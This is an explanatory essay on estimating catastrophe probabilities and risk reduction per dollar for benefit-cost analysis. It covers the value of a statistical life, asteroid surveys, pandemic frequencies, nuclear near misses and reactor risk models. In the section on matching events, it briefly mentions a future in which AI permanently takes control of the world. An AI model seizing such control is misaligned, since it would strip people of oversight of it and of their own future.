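# Estimating Catastrophe Probabilities and Risk Reduction per Dollar for Benefit-Cost Analysis

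## The calculation and its two uncertain inputs

Benefit-cost analysis compares a policy's benefits and costs in money, and the policy passes if the benefits exceed the costs. Governments use the method mostly for familiar hazards such as car crashes or arsenic in drinking water, where records show roughly how many people die now. In principle, it also applies to catastrophes such as nuclear wars, pandemics from engineered viruses and disasters involving advanced AI.

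The benefit-cost result for a catastrophe depends on two quantities that nobody can observe directly. The first is the baseline probability, the chance that the catastrophe happens in a stated period if the government does not adopt the policy. Experts and professional forecasters have given baselines for the same event that differ by a factor of a hundred. The second is how much a given sum of money lowers that probability. The rest of the arithmetic is fairly simple.

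### The price of a small cut in risk

If a safety rule lowers the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, one fewer person will die on average, though nobody can say who. Analysts call this one expected death averted and calculate it by multiplying the number of people by the reduction in each person's risk.

Analysts put a money value on reductions in the risk of death using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the total a population would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. In an example from the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, 100,000 people would each pay $50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, which gives a VSL of $5 million. Because the VSL is a price for reducing risk across many people, it has little to do with what anyone would spend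 to rescue a particular person.

Economists estimate the VSL by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or by observing their choices. The second method uses evidence from purchases such as bike helmets and smoke alarms, and from the extra pay for dangerous jobs (Shulman and Thornley, *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*). US agencies rely mainly on the wage evidence. The US Department of Transportation's (DOT) *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars, up from $9.1 million for 2012. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) sets a central value of $14.1 million for the US health department, with a low of $6.6 million and a high of $21.5 million.

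Analysts discount future benefits at a fixed annual rate because money spent today could have earned a return elsewhere and because people prefer good things sooner. US agencies commonly use rates of 3% and 7%, at which a dollar of benefit ten years away is worth about 74 cents and 51 cents today. Rising incomes slightly offset this discounting, since richer people pay more for safety. Kearsley's central VSL therefore grows to $15.6 million by 2035, before discounting.

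### The core formula

Put together, the benefit of a programme that makes a catastrophe less likely is

**benefit = absolute risk reduction × people exposed × share killed × VSL × discount factor**

The absolute risk reduction is the fall in the catastrophe's probability, in percentage points (pp). "People exposed" means the population whose deaths the analysis counts, often one country's. The share killed is the fraction of them who die if the catastrophe happens. The discount factor is 1/(1 + i)^t for a benefit t years away at an annual rate i. The formula counts only deaths, not illness or economic damage.

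The first term has two parts of its own:

**absolute risk reduction = baseline probability × relative risk reduction**

The relative reduction is the fall as a share of the baseline. A large relative reduction can be misleading because the absolute reduction also depends on the baseline. A programme that halves a risk of 1 in a million removes 0.00005 percentage points, while one that cuts a risk of 1 in 100 by a hundredth of its value removes 0.01 percentage points, two hundred times as much.

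A hypothetical country of 100 million people faces a 0.5% risk per decade of an event that would kill 20 million of them. A $50 billion programme would cut that risk by a tenth, to 0.45%, an absolute reduction of 0.05pp. It would therefore avert 0.0005 × 20 million = 10,000 expected deaths. With a VSL of $10 million and no discounting, the benefit is $100 billion, twice the cost. The risk reduction per dollar is the absolute reduction divided by the cost, or 0.001pp per billion dollars.

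Now change only the two uncertain inputs.

| Baseline per decade | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | Expected deaths averted | Benefit | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 0.05pp | 10,000 | $100 billion | 2 |
| 0.05% | 10% | 0.005pp | 1,000 | $10 billion | 0.2 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 0.005pp | 1,000 | $10 billion | 0.2 |
| 0.17% | 3.3% | 0.0056pp | 1,100 | $11 billion | 0.22 |

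Because the formula is a product, an error in either input passes straight into the result. A baseline ten times too high turns a programme that loses $40 billion into one that seems to gain $50 billion. In the last row each input is only three times lower than in the first, which would count as a good guess in this field, and the ratio still falls by a factor of nine. (Break-even analysis runs the sum backwards and finds how large the risk reduction must be to cover the cost; here it is 0.025pp.)

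Multiplying the best guesses for the two inputs gives the right average only if the inputs are uncorrelated. Suppose analysts consider two cases equally likely. In one, the baseline is 0.9% and the programme cuts it by 2%. In the other, the baseline is 0.1% and the programme cuts it by 18%. The average baseline is 0.5% and the average relative reduction is 10%, as in the first row. But the absolute reduction is 0.018pp in both cases, so the true benefit-cost ratio is 0.72 and the programme fails the test. Something like this could easily happen if the threats that make a risk high are also the ones that spending does least to reduce.

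Discounting matters less than either probability, though it can change the result when benefits and costs are close. If the country spends the $50 billion at once and the whole benefit comes ten years later, a 7% discount rate cuts the benefit to $51 billion, which barely exceeds the cost.

The ratio is a convenient summary, but it doesn't show how large the net benefit is. A $1 million programme with $5 million of benefits has a better ratio than the invented programme, but it gains the country only $4 million, compared with $50 billion. OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023), the White House budget office's guidance for agencies, warned against using ratios to indicate net benefits for a similar reason. OMB rescinded that version in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

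### Using the VSL for very large risks

Whether the VSL can be applied to events that could kill millions depends on how much the programme changes each person's risk, not on the size of the catastrophe. The VSL comes from small individual risks, often around 1 in 10,000 a year. In the invented case, each person's chance of dying falls by 0.05pp × 20%, or 1 in 10,000 over a decade, which is well within the range where the VSL makes sense.

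Cardoso and Dahis, in *Calculating the economic value of non-marginal mortality risk reductions*, point out that multiplying deaths averted by a fixed VSL is inaccurate when a policy removes a large risk, because the VSL is a marginal rate of exchange. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, calculated how fast the value falls for a person with $60,000, a 1% risk of dying that year and a VSL of $10 million. If the VSL rises in proportion to wealth, this person would pay $992 to cut the risk by 1 in 10,000, which is $9.9 million per expected death averted. The value falls to $9.2 million for a cut of 1 in 1,000 and to $4.9 million for a cut of 1 in 100, which would take $48,600 of the person's $60,000. Hammitt doubts that a household could pay that much.

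A high baseline risk of death, by contrast, raises the VSL. Someone who will probably die anyway has less reason to save money, so they will pay more for each small cut in risk. In Hammitt's model the VSL can nearly double, to $19.8 million, when the chance of surviving the year drops from 99% to 50%.

Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, go further and expect that people would pay much more than the VSL to avoid certain death. That is hard to reconcile with a limited budget, because by their own account the average VSL estimate is around seven times lifetime income or consumption, more than any individual could pay. They also warn that the VSL need not add up across a whole population, which seems right. At $14.1 million each, the total for 330 million Americans is about $4,650 trillion, which the country could never pay. A programme that removed a 1 in 100 risk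 of death for everybody would run into this limit, but one that cut a risk by a few hundredths of a percentage point would not.

People might pay extra to avoid deaths that are dreaded, novel or catastrophic, but Hammitt finds only weak evidence on how much. For most programmes, then, the VSL is uncertain by a factor of about three, going by the health department's range, and the probabilities are usually much more uncertain.

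### Matching the period and the event

Forecasters give probabilities for different periods, while a budget covers a few years. Converting between periods requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over time, usually that its rate is constant. If the chance of catastrophe in a decade is x, the chance of getting through ten decades without one is (1 − x)^10. For a 17% risk per century, 1 − (1 − x)^10 = 0.17, so x is about 1.85%. Simply dividing by ten gives 1.7%, which is close enough here, but the error grows with the risk. A 90% risk per century is about 21% per decade, while dividing by ten gives 9%.

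The constant rate is itself a guess. Shulman and Thornley, who use this conversion to argue for more spending on prevention, concede that the most dangerous years for AI and pandemics may be more than a decade off, though they think better preparation by then may partly offset the higher risk. Mismatching the periods causes a larger error. If the 0.5% in the invented case were a risk per century, the baseline per decade would be 0.05% and the programme would fall to the second row of the table.

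Mismatched definitions of the event cause similar errors that are harder to spot. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey in which the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, or about 20% over 75 years at a constant rate. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that other biorisk experts, in a 2022 forecasting tournament, gave a median of 3% for an engineered pathogen killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and 1% for one causing extinction. Different people answered different questions, so the comparison is rough, but pairing the probability of the smallest event with the death toll of a larger one would inflate the benefit several times over.

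The definition of the event also affects how much forecasters disagree, so an analyst can't say how disputed the risk is without specifying the event. The same tournament included superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Their median for the engineered-pathogen catastrophe was 0.8%, about a quarter of the experts' figure. Their median for extinction was 0.01%, a hundredth of the experts' figure. For all causes together, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the experts' medians as 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction.

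Shulman and Thornley put the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people at 17% over a century. They combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. But the first two figures are for existential catastrophes, which Ord defines as destroying humanity's long-term potential, and the third is for full-scale nuclear war. As Shulman and Thornley acknowledge, the 3% leaves out a pandemic that killed billions but left civilisation able to recover, whereas the 10% would include a future in which AI permanently took control without killing most people, which should not count towards a risk of mass death.

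The share killed must also fit the definition. "At least 10% of humanity" covers everything from 10% to extinction, so the average toll is above 10%, and using 10% gives a cautious estimate. The relative reduction must refer to the same event. For example, better laboratory safety might prevent many small outbreaks but do little about a deliberate attack with the worst pathogen.

### Why both inputs are hard to know

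Even if we knew that the baseline risk was exactly 0.5% per decade, we could not predict in which decade a catastrophe would occur, just as we cannot predict the next toss of a fair coin. This kind of uncertainty is called variability, and the formula already accounts for it by using averages.

Lack of knowledge is a different problem, as when analysts don't know whether the baseline is 0.5% or 0.05%. OMB's 2023 circular distinguishes difficulty in measuring something from doubt about which model describes it, and notes that doubt about models is harder to express statistically. In principle, more research can reduce either one. If analysts can agree on how likely each possible baseline is, they can still calculate an expected benefit by averaging over them.

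Under deep uncertainty, analysts have no agreed average to put into the formula. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses the term for cases where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Two competent analysts can then reach opposite conclusions without either making an arithmetic error.

Catastrophes are often in this condition because they are rare or have never happened. No event has ever killed 5 billion people, so there is no past frequency to calculate. Shulman and Thornley instead use near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, statistical extrapolation and trends in technology. All of this evidence is much more useful for estimating the baseline risk than for estimating how much a programme would reduce it.

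To make sense of a small absolute reduction in risk, Shulman and Thornley imagine a very large set of worlds like this one that differ only in what nobody knows. In 2,000 such worlds, the invented country would suffer its catastrophe in ten without the programme and in nine with it. Telling those two rates apart by observation, at the usual standards of statistical confidence, would take roughly 300,000 decades with the programme and another 300,000 without it. In the one world where the programme prevents the catastrophe, people would live through an uneventful decade, and nothing would distinguish their world from the 1,990 where no catastrophe was coming.

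## Probabilities from past events

A count of past events gives a probability if the events keep occurring at the same average rate and one does not make another more likely. If they occur r times a year on average, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−rt), which is almost exactly r × t when r × t is small. A rate estimated from 100 events is usually right to within about 20%, but one estimated from three could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

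### Counting asteroids

Asteroids suit this method unusually well because astronomers can count the objects that pass near the Earth and calculate how often such orbits end in a collision, without waiting for impacts. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) simulated five million near-Earth objects over 150 years. Three hit the Earth, a rate of 4 hits per billion objects per year. By mid-2023 telescopes had found 10,502 objects wider than 140 metres, the size at which an impact can devastate a region. Three estimates of the share already found average 46%, which implies 22,800 objects in total. Multiplying that total by the hit rate gives a 0.0091% chance of an impact each year, or about one impact every 11,000 years.

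Nugent and colleagues gauge the uncertainty by supposing that one more or one fewer object had hit, which gives a range of 0.006% to 0.012%. This range is too narrow, because the usual 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8. Their simulation alone is therefore consistent with any rate between 0.002% and 0.027%. Other studies narrow that range. Two recent ones in their comparison put the rate at 0.004%, and the astronomer Ernst Öpik estimated 0.0046% in 1958.

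In *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization*, a report for NASA, Stokes, Barbee and colleagues (2017) estimated the share of asteroids already found from the fraction of a telescope's detections that were already in the catalogue. If a telescope searches without regard to what astronomers know, and half the asteroids it detects are in the catalogue, then astronomers have found roughly half of the total. Simulations correct for asteroids whose orbits make them easier to see. Craters on the Moon provide a longer record, though for small asteroids they have suggested lower numbers than the telescopes do.

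### What an asteroid survey buys

An asteroid survey reduces risk by finding an object on course to hit Earth early enough to deflect it. Such a find is unlikely, since nearly every object a survey detects turns out to be harmless for the next century, but it would probably leave decades for deflection. The absolute risk reduction is the chance of an impact, times the chance that the survey finds the object in time, times the chance that deflection works. Astronomers can measure or simulate the first two. The only test of deflection is NASA's DART mission, which changed the speed of an asteroid moon about 150 metres wide by 2.6 millimetres per second.

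NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) combined these elements in a benefit-cost analysis. It estimated that objects still missed in 2008 by the surveys of the time would cause about 300 casualties a year, averaged over very long periods. A better search could remove 90% of the risk from objects under a kilometre wide, for $236 million to $397 million. The study valued each casualty at $1.6 million by scaling a US value of a statistical life of about $7 million down to average world income. At that value, averting 270 casualties a year is worth $430 million annually.

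The new search systems in the team's main case returned 11 to 131 times their cost within ten years. Nearly all paid for themselves in the first year of operation, even under pessimistic assumptions about the benefits.

Two features of the analysis inflate these results. To account for property damage, the team counted everyone in the path of a tsunami as a casualty, though it thought that perhaps 10% of them would die. Tsunamis made up 53% of the total, so counting only expected deaths would cut the 300 to about 150. The team also seems to have corrected for inflation without otherwise discounting, since its returns grow by the same amount every year from the tenth to the hundredth. Discounting would change the results little over ten years but a great deal over a hundred. The search would still pass the test after either correction.

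Stokes and colleagues repeated the exercise fourteen years later, with a better count of asteroids and better models of the damage.

| | 2003 study | 2017 update |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Earth objects over 140 m | about 96,000 | about 25,000 |
| Average time between impacts of that size | about 6,000 years | about 25,000 years |
| Expected casualties a year from undiscovered objects | about 300 (in 2008) | about 180 (in 2023) |
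| Share of these from worldwide climate effects | 30% | 95% |
| Share from tsunamis | 53% | about 1% |
| Cost of the recommended search | $236–397 million | $750 million–$2 billion |

The first two entries for 2003 come from a single straight line that the team fitted, on a logarithmic scale, to its counts of large and very small asteroids. The line was well above the true number of mid-sized asteroids. Correcting this overestimate cut the estimated rate of one of the best-measured catastrophes by a factor of four and reduced the estimated tsunami risk almost to zero. The benefit-cost ratios also fell. After five years of operation, they ranged from 0.7 for the worst system to 17.7 for the best, and most of the space telescopes broke even in their second or third year.

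Even for asteroids, damage is harder to estimate than frequency. In 2003 the team was unsure how large an asteroid must be to disrupt the climate of the whole planet. It expected undiscovered large objects to cause an average of 88 casualties a year, but that estimate fell to 3 when the team multiplied the threshold impact energy by four and rose to 695 when it divided the threshold by four.

The cost estimates have also risen. NASA has committed to a development budget of $1.2 billion for NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope due for launch by June 2028, and will pay about $100 million more for the launch. According to Gizmodo's *NASA’s Next Asteroid-Hunting Telescope Will Launch Later and Cost More Than Expected*, the earlier estimate was at most $600 million. The most similar design in the 2017 update had a benefit-cost ratio of 3.3 after five years, so its benefits would still exceed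 its costs at twice the price. Looking for asteroids remains justified despite large errors in both inputs because the estimated benefits originally exceeded the costs by a wide margin.

### Four centuries of epidemics

Epidemiologists have to estimate the probability of a pandemic from past ones, because nobody can count the viruses that might cause the next. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) covers 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. It leaves out later ones because vaccines and modern treatments changed how epidemics end. The date, duration and death toll are known for 182 of the 395. Another 108 killed fewer than 10,000 people, and only the date and duration are known for the remaining 105.

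Intensity measures an event's size as deaths per year divided by the world's population. The influenza of 1918 to 1920 killed about 32 million people over three years, out of a little under 1.9 billion, so its intensity was 5.7 per thousand per year, the highest in the data.

The calculation has two parts. One is a distribution of intensity, which gives the chance that an epidemic, once it happens, is at least as bad as some level i (in deaths per thousand per year):

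**H(i) = 0.38 × (1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001) / 0.0113)^(−1/1.40)**

The 0.38 is the share of epidemics that exceed the lowest intensity the curve covers. For i = 5.7 the formula gives 0.35%, so about one epidemic in 290 should be as intense as the 1918 influenza. The other part of the estimate is the number of epidemics per year, which varied ninefold over the period. Marani and colleagues let this number change over time but kept the distribution of intensities fixed.

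Based on the number of epidemics recorded from 2000 to 2019, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 flu has a 0.25% chance of occurring in any year, or about once in 400 years. Based on the number recorded around 1918, it was once in 91 years. An epidemic as intense as Covid-19, with the 2.5 million deaths a year recorded by mid-2021, has a 1.7% chance of occurring in any year, or about once in 59 years. Marani and colleagues think the death toll might have been eight times higher without lockdowns and other measures, and an epidemic of that intensity should occur once in 209 years.

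Smitham and Glassman (2021), in *The Next Pandemic Could Come Soon and Be Deadlier*, report simulations that put the chance of a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 at 2.5% to 3.3% a year. This is up to twice the figure from the historical data, which is decent agreement for a quantity of this kind.

In *Pandemic risk*, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018) used such probabilities to estimate the expected annual loss from influenza pandemics. They fitted a curve for the chance that a pandemic exceeds each level of severity, and obtained an average of 720,000 deaths a year. Including both lost income and the value of the lives, they estimated the loss at about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of global income. On that estimate, a programme that cut the risk by 1% at every level of severity would be worth $5 billion a year. Most of the loss comes from rare, severe pandemics, for which there is the least evidence.

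### Extrapolating beyond the worst event

For large epidemics, the curve of Marani and colleagues becomes a power law, in which multiplying the size of an event by ten always divides the chance of exceeding it by the same factor. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when the chance of extreme values falls this slowly. Human height is not heavy-tailed, since a few adults are over two metres tall but none is over three.

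The exponent determines how slowly probability falls as intensity rises. Marani and colleagues estimate it at 0.71 (ignoring the minus sign), so an epidemic ten times as intense is about five times (10^0.71) less likely. The next table starts from their figure of one in 400 years for the 1918 influenza and shows what different exponents imply for events that nobody has seen.

| Exponent | 10 times the intensity of 1918 (5.7% of humanity a year) | 100 times (57% a year) |
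|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | once in 1,500 years | once in 5,300 years |
| 0.71 (fitted) | once in 2,100 years | once in 10,500 years |
| 0.98 | once in 3,800 years | once in 36,500 years |
| 1.5 | once in 12,600 years | once in 400,000 years |

In a conference abstract from the same year, Marani and colleagues extrapolated this way themselves. They estimated that a pandemic killing most of the world's population should now occur more often than once every 12,000 years, assuming a vaccine takes a year to arrive.

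The data leave the exponent uncertain. The 95% interval that Marani and colleagues give for the 1918 event, 332 to 489 years, reflects only part of this uncertainty. They obtained it by randomly changing each historical death toll by up to 50%, which allows for bad records but not for chance variation in which epidemics occurred. A standard approximation for the 151 epidemics on their curve gives an exponent between about 0.56 and 0.98, the first and third rows of the table. Across that range, the chance of the worst event varies by a factor of seven. The true range for that chance is wider, because the table holds the frequency of the 1918 event fixed, and that frequency also depends on the fitted curve.

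When the exponent is below 1, expected deaths depend mostly on where the analyst cuts off the curve and on the part of the curve with no data. With an exponent of 0.71, an epidemic ten times larger is only five times rarer, so each tenfold increase in size adds about twice as much to expected deaths as the one before. The average therefore grows without limit unless the analyst caps the death toll, at the world's population or lower. With an exponent of 1.5, each tenfold increase would add only a third as much as the one before, and the events on record would account for most of the total.

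The power law may also not continue beyond the data. Very lethal diseases might burn out or provoke a stronger response, and there is no obvious reason why smallpox, cholera and an unknown virus should lie on one curve. The asteroid team's straight line was wrong by a factor of four in the middle of its range, even though the team had observations on both sides. Extrapolations beyond the data, including Millett and Snyder-Beattie's for biological attacks, are better evidence that very large events are possible than of how often they happen.

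### Events that have never happened

If no event has occurred in n years, statisticians can still set an upper limit on the yearly probability p. For a constant p, the chance of n years without an event is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. If p were any higher, the chance of seeing no events in n years would be less than 5%.

In the 77 years since the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power, no two countries have fought a nuclear war. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/77, or just under 4% a year. This bound is weak because it amounts to about one chance in three per decade. It would take 600 decades without an event to show that its risk is below 0.5% per decade, the baseline for the hypothetical country in the previous section.

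The benefit-cost formula also needs an average probability, not an upper bound. Laplace's rule of succession gives one: after k events in n trials, the chance of an event in the next trial is (k + 1)/(n + 2). For nuclear war this is 1/79, or 1.3% a year, and about 11% over the next decade. The rule assumes that every probability from 0% to 100% was equally plausible at the outset, which implies a 50% chance of nuclear war in the first year. It also gives the same answer for any event that hasn't happened since 1949, however implausible. For a catastrophe that a five-year-old technology hasn't yet caused, it gives 1 in 7 a year, nearly all of which comes from the starting assumption.

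Much longer records do produce useful bounds. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. They conclude that the chance of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. (The rule of three would give 1 in 67,000. Their first figure is lower because it uses a 10% threshold in place of 5%.)

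### Near misses

Because catastrophes are rare, analysts also count near misses. In 1979 a training tape made American warning screens show a Soviet attack. A faulty computer chip caused more false alarms in 1980. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. In 1995 Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile.

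The rate of catastrophe is the rate of near misses times the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe. Four alarms in 77 years is about one every 19 years. If each had a 1% chance of starting a war, the risk from such alarms was 0.05% a year, and if each had a 10% chance, it was 0.5%. None of the four led to war, but four alarms are too few to show which estimate is closer. Even a 50% chance of war from each alarm could not be ruled out at the usual 5% level.

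For asteroids, this second factor is a matter of geometry. Roughly one in a few thousand of the objects that pass closer than the Moon will hit the Earth, so near misses are excellent evidence of the risk. For false alarms, it depends on what a few officers and leaders would have done and how tense relations were at the time. The number of near misses is also uncertain, because governments keep some incidents secret and there is no agreed definition of a near miss. People can also disagree about whether an alarm that officers caught within minutes shows that the system is dangerous or that its checks work. Near misses make a risk of one in a million a year hard to believe, but they do little to narrow the range between 0.05% and 0.5%.

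### The missing victims

However dangerous the past was, anyone examining it will find that humanity did not go extinct. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes records of the most destructive events misleadingly sparse, especially for the recent past, because a large enough event would have left no one to record it.

Researchers disagree about how much survivorship bias matters. If two kinds of planet were equally common, one with an extinction risk of 1 in a million a year and the other 1 in 10,000, then after 200,000 years about 82% of the first kind would still have inhabitants, compared with two in a billion of the second. Survivors on both kinds would see the same unbroken record, but almost all of them would live on the safer kind. Someone who reasons as if they were a random survivor should therefore still conclude that their planet is probably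 the safer kind. For those who reject this reasoning, a long history is much weaker evidence of safety. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors think survivorship bias is unlikely to change their bounds.

This bias is serious only for extinction and events that come close to it, so it matters little for most benefit-cost analyses. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would have left billions of survivors to record it, so its absence from modern records is evidence that such pandemics are rare. Lunar craters avoid the bias almost entirely because they remain whether or not anyone on Earth survives.

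### When technology changes the rate

All these methods assume that the future will resemble the period from which the events were counted. This is safe for asteroids over any period that matters to a budget, but for epidemics it already fails in the historical data. The estimated interval between events like the 1918 influenza is 91 years or 400 years, depending on which decades are used to count epidemics. Marani and colleagues also consider a tripling of the rate at which new diseases emerge, in line with the increase that other researchers have found between 1940 and 2000. That would shorten the interval from 400 years to 127.

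Advances in medicine, by contrast, could make the estimate of one in 400 too high, because it combines a recent count of epidemics with a distribution of severity from before 1945, when doctors had few antibiotics or vaccines. The data contain no engineered pathogens, so the fitted curve cannot include the risk from them, whatever its exponent. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors note a similar limit to their own result, that the long survival of the species does not guarantee its safety from nuclear war or biological weapons, which earlier generations did not face.

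A record without a catastrophe is much less informative if the risk has been rising. Suppose that the yearly risk of some catastrophe has doubled every ten years for a century, and it has never happened. Most of those years were far safer than the present, so the century is only as informative about today's risk as 14 years at today's level would be. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 20% a year, compared with 3% if the risk had been constant. This bound depends on the doubling time, which cannot be estimated from a century without a single event.

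## Probabilities from models of how a catastrophe would happen

When an event has no useful record, analysts can describe the steps that would lead to it, estimate each step and multiply:

**P(catastrophe) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, if step 1 happens) × … × P(last step, if all the others happen)**

If the catastrophe could happen in several ways, analysts estimate the probability of each and add the results, which is accurate enough when all the probabilities are small. Some steps in a sequence may be common enough to have their own records, even if nobody has ever seen the whole sequence.

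A model like this can also help estimate risk reduction per dollar, because most prevention programmes act on a particular step. Halving the probability of one step halves the risk from every sequence that includes it, as long as the probabilities of the other steps stay the same.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers have used this method longer than almost anyone. The US Atomic Energy Commission originally relied on a poll of experts to estimate the probability of the worst kind of reactor accident, which it put at about one in a million per reactor per year. It admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

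The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, calculated the probability of a reactor accident instead of relying on a poll. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, led a team of 60 people for three years, at a cost of about $4 million. The team used diagrams called event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works backwards to the pump failures, valve failures and operator errors that could cause it. Engineers had data on how often pumps and valves fail, so the team could calculate a failure rate for a whole system even if that system had never failed.

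In a simplified example with invented numbers, a large pipe at a nuclear plant bursts once in 1,000 years, and emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, which melts the core once in 100,000 years. The plant also loses outside power once in ten years, and its other cooling systems then fail one time in 2,500, which melts the core once in 25,000 years. Together, these sequences melt the core once in 20,000 years. Halving the emergency cooling's failure rate would halve the first risk but reduce the total by only 10%, because power cuts account for 80% of it.

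Rasmussen's team also put the chance of a melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, after screening thousands of possible sequences. They thought most melts would kill nobody, and put the chance of an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths at 1 in 100 million per reactor per year. They estimated that their accident probabilities were generally uncertain by a factor of five in either direction. They admitted that they could not prove they had considered every sequence, but thought it unlikely that they had missed an important one.

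### Prediction and experience

Fuel has since melted in enough commercial reactors to test this estimate. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju 2014) counts eight reactors with significant fuel melting by the end of 2012, three of them at Fukushima. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

| Record | Core melts | Reactor-years | Melts expected at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
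| World, to 2012 | 8 | 15,247 | 0.8 |
| World, counting Fukushima once | 6 | 15,247 | 0.8 |
| United States, to the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 | 1 | about 400 | 0.02 |
| United States, to the present | 1 | more than 4,000 | at least 0.2 |

The worldwide rate is one core melt in about 1,900 reactor-years, or one in 2,500 if Fukushima counts as a single melt. Rose and Sweeting (2016) obtained one in 3,704 from a different list of accidents. All three rates are well above one in 20,000 per reactor-year. If that were the true rate and accidents were independent, the chance of six or more accidents would have been about 1 in 7,000.

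However, Rasmussen's team studied only American water-cooled reactors, and the eight include Chernobyl and two French gas-cooled reactors. The estimate fits the American record much better. If it was right, a melt within the first 400 reactor-years was unlucky, with a chance of about 2%, but the chance of one melt by now was roughly one in five. The American record is therefore too short to show that the estimate was wrong, and the worldwide record mostly shows that the estimate should not have been applied to other countries' reactors.

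Reviewers disagreed about the estimate even before Three Mile Island. According to a summary by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that the error bounds were greatly understated. The Commission then stopped treating the study's overall risk figures as reliable. A contractor's reply, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, concluded that the estimate was probably 12 times too high, but agreed that the error bounds were too narrow, by a factor of 13.

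More recent calculations give much lower risks. Raju cites manufacturers' estimates of one melt in 1.4 million years for a French design and one in 2 million for an American one. He argues that the worldwide record rules out such rates, even if safety has improved exponentially. His claim is a little too strong, because none of the eight melts happened in these new designs. But the rates of extreme earthquakes and tsunamis are poorly known, so a figure of one in 2 million is hard to justify.

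### Failures that happen together

General Electric calculated in 1966 that its reactors had a one-in-a-million chance per year of catastrophic failure. It multiplied the failure probabilities of three major subsystems, each of which it expected to fail once in a hundred years. This method is correct only if the failures are independent. If a flood disables all three subsystems at once every 10,000 years, the risk is about 1 in 10,000 per year, a hundred times higher, and almost all of it comes from the flood.

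Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators, and the tsunami disabled twelve of them at once. Raju supposes that each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures were independent, the chance of exactly twelve failing in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion.

Engineers can add shared causes to a model once they have thought of them. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) argue in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* that the standard calculation still can't represent the dependence between a plant's protections and the events that test them, and that this biases its results downwards. Omitting accident sequences also biases the results downwards, because each one would add to the total.

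Fault trees have been more useful for finding weak points in a plant than for calculating its overall risk. This matters for benefit-cost analysis because a model can misestimate the total risk and still correctly show that a second source of cooling water would remove a large share of it. But the model overstates that share if it omits other accident sequences that the extra water would not prevent.

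### Adversaries who adapt

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security adapted the reactor method to bioterrorism. Its model divided an attack into 17 stages, covered 28 biological agents and used thousands of probabilities from experts. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* counted up to 350 million paths through the model for each agent. The model treated the terrorists' own decisions, such as which target to attack, as random events, even though terrorists, unlike a reactor's pumps, look for the weakest part of a defence.

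A National Research Council committee reviewed the model in 2008 and objected that the analysis should calculate the probability of an adversary choosing a course of action, not take it as an input. This is because terrorists observe a country's defences and pick whatever serves their goals best.

Holding attack probabilities fixed can greatly exaggerate what a programme achieves, even if those probabilities give a reasonable baseline. Suppose experts think terrorists would attack building A with a probability of 80% and building B with 20%, and an attack on either would succeed half the time. The government then protects A, so that only one attack in ten there would succeed. If the 80% and 20% stay fixed, the overall chance of success falls from 50% to 18%. If the terrorists notice and switch to B, it stays at 50% and the spending has not reduced the risk.

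The committee proposed models in which the attacker responds to the defence. In one of them, the government invests first, the terrorists choose their best attack, and the government then responds using what it has bought. These models need assumptions about what terrorists want and know, which are also uncertain, but they don't assume that terrorists ignore new defences.

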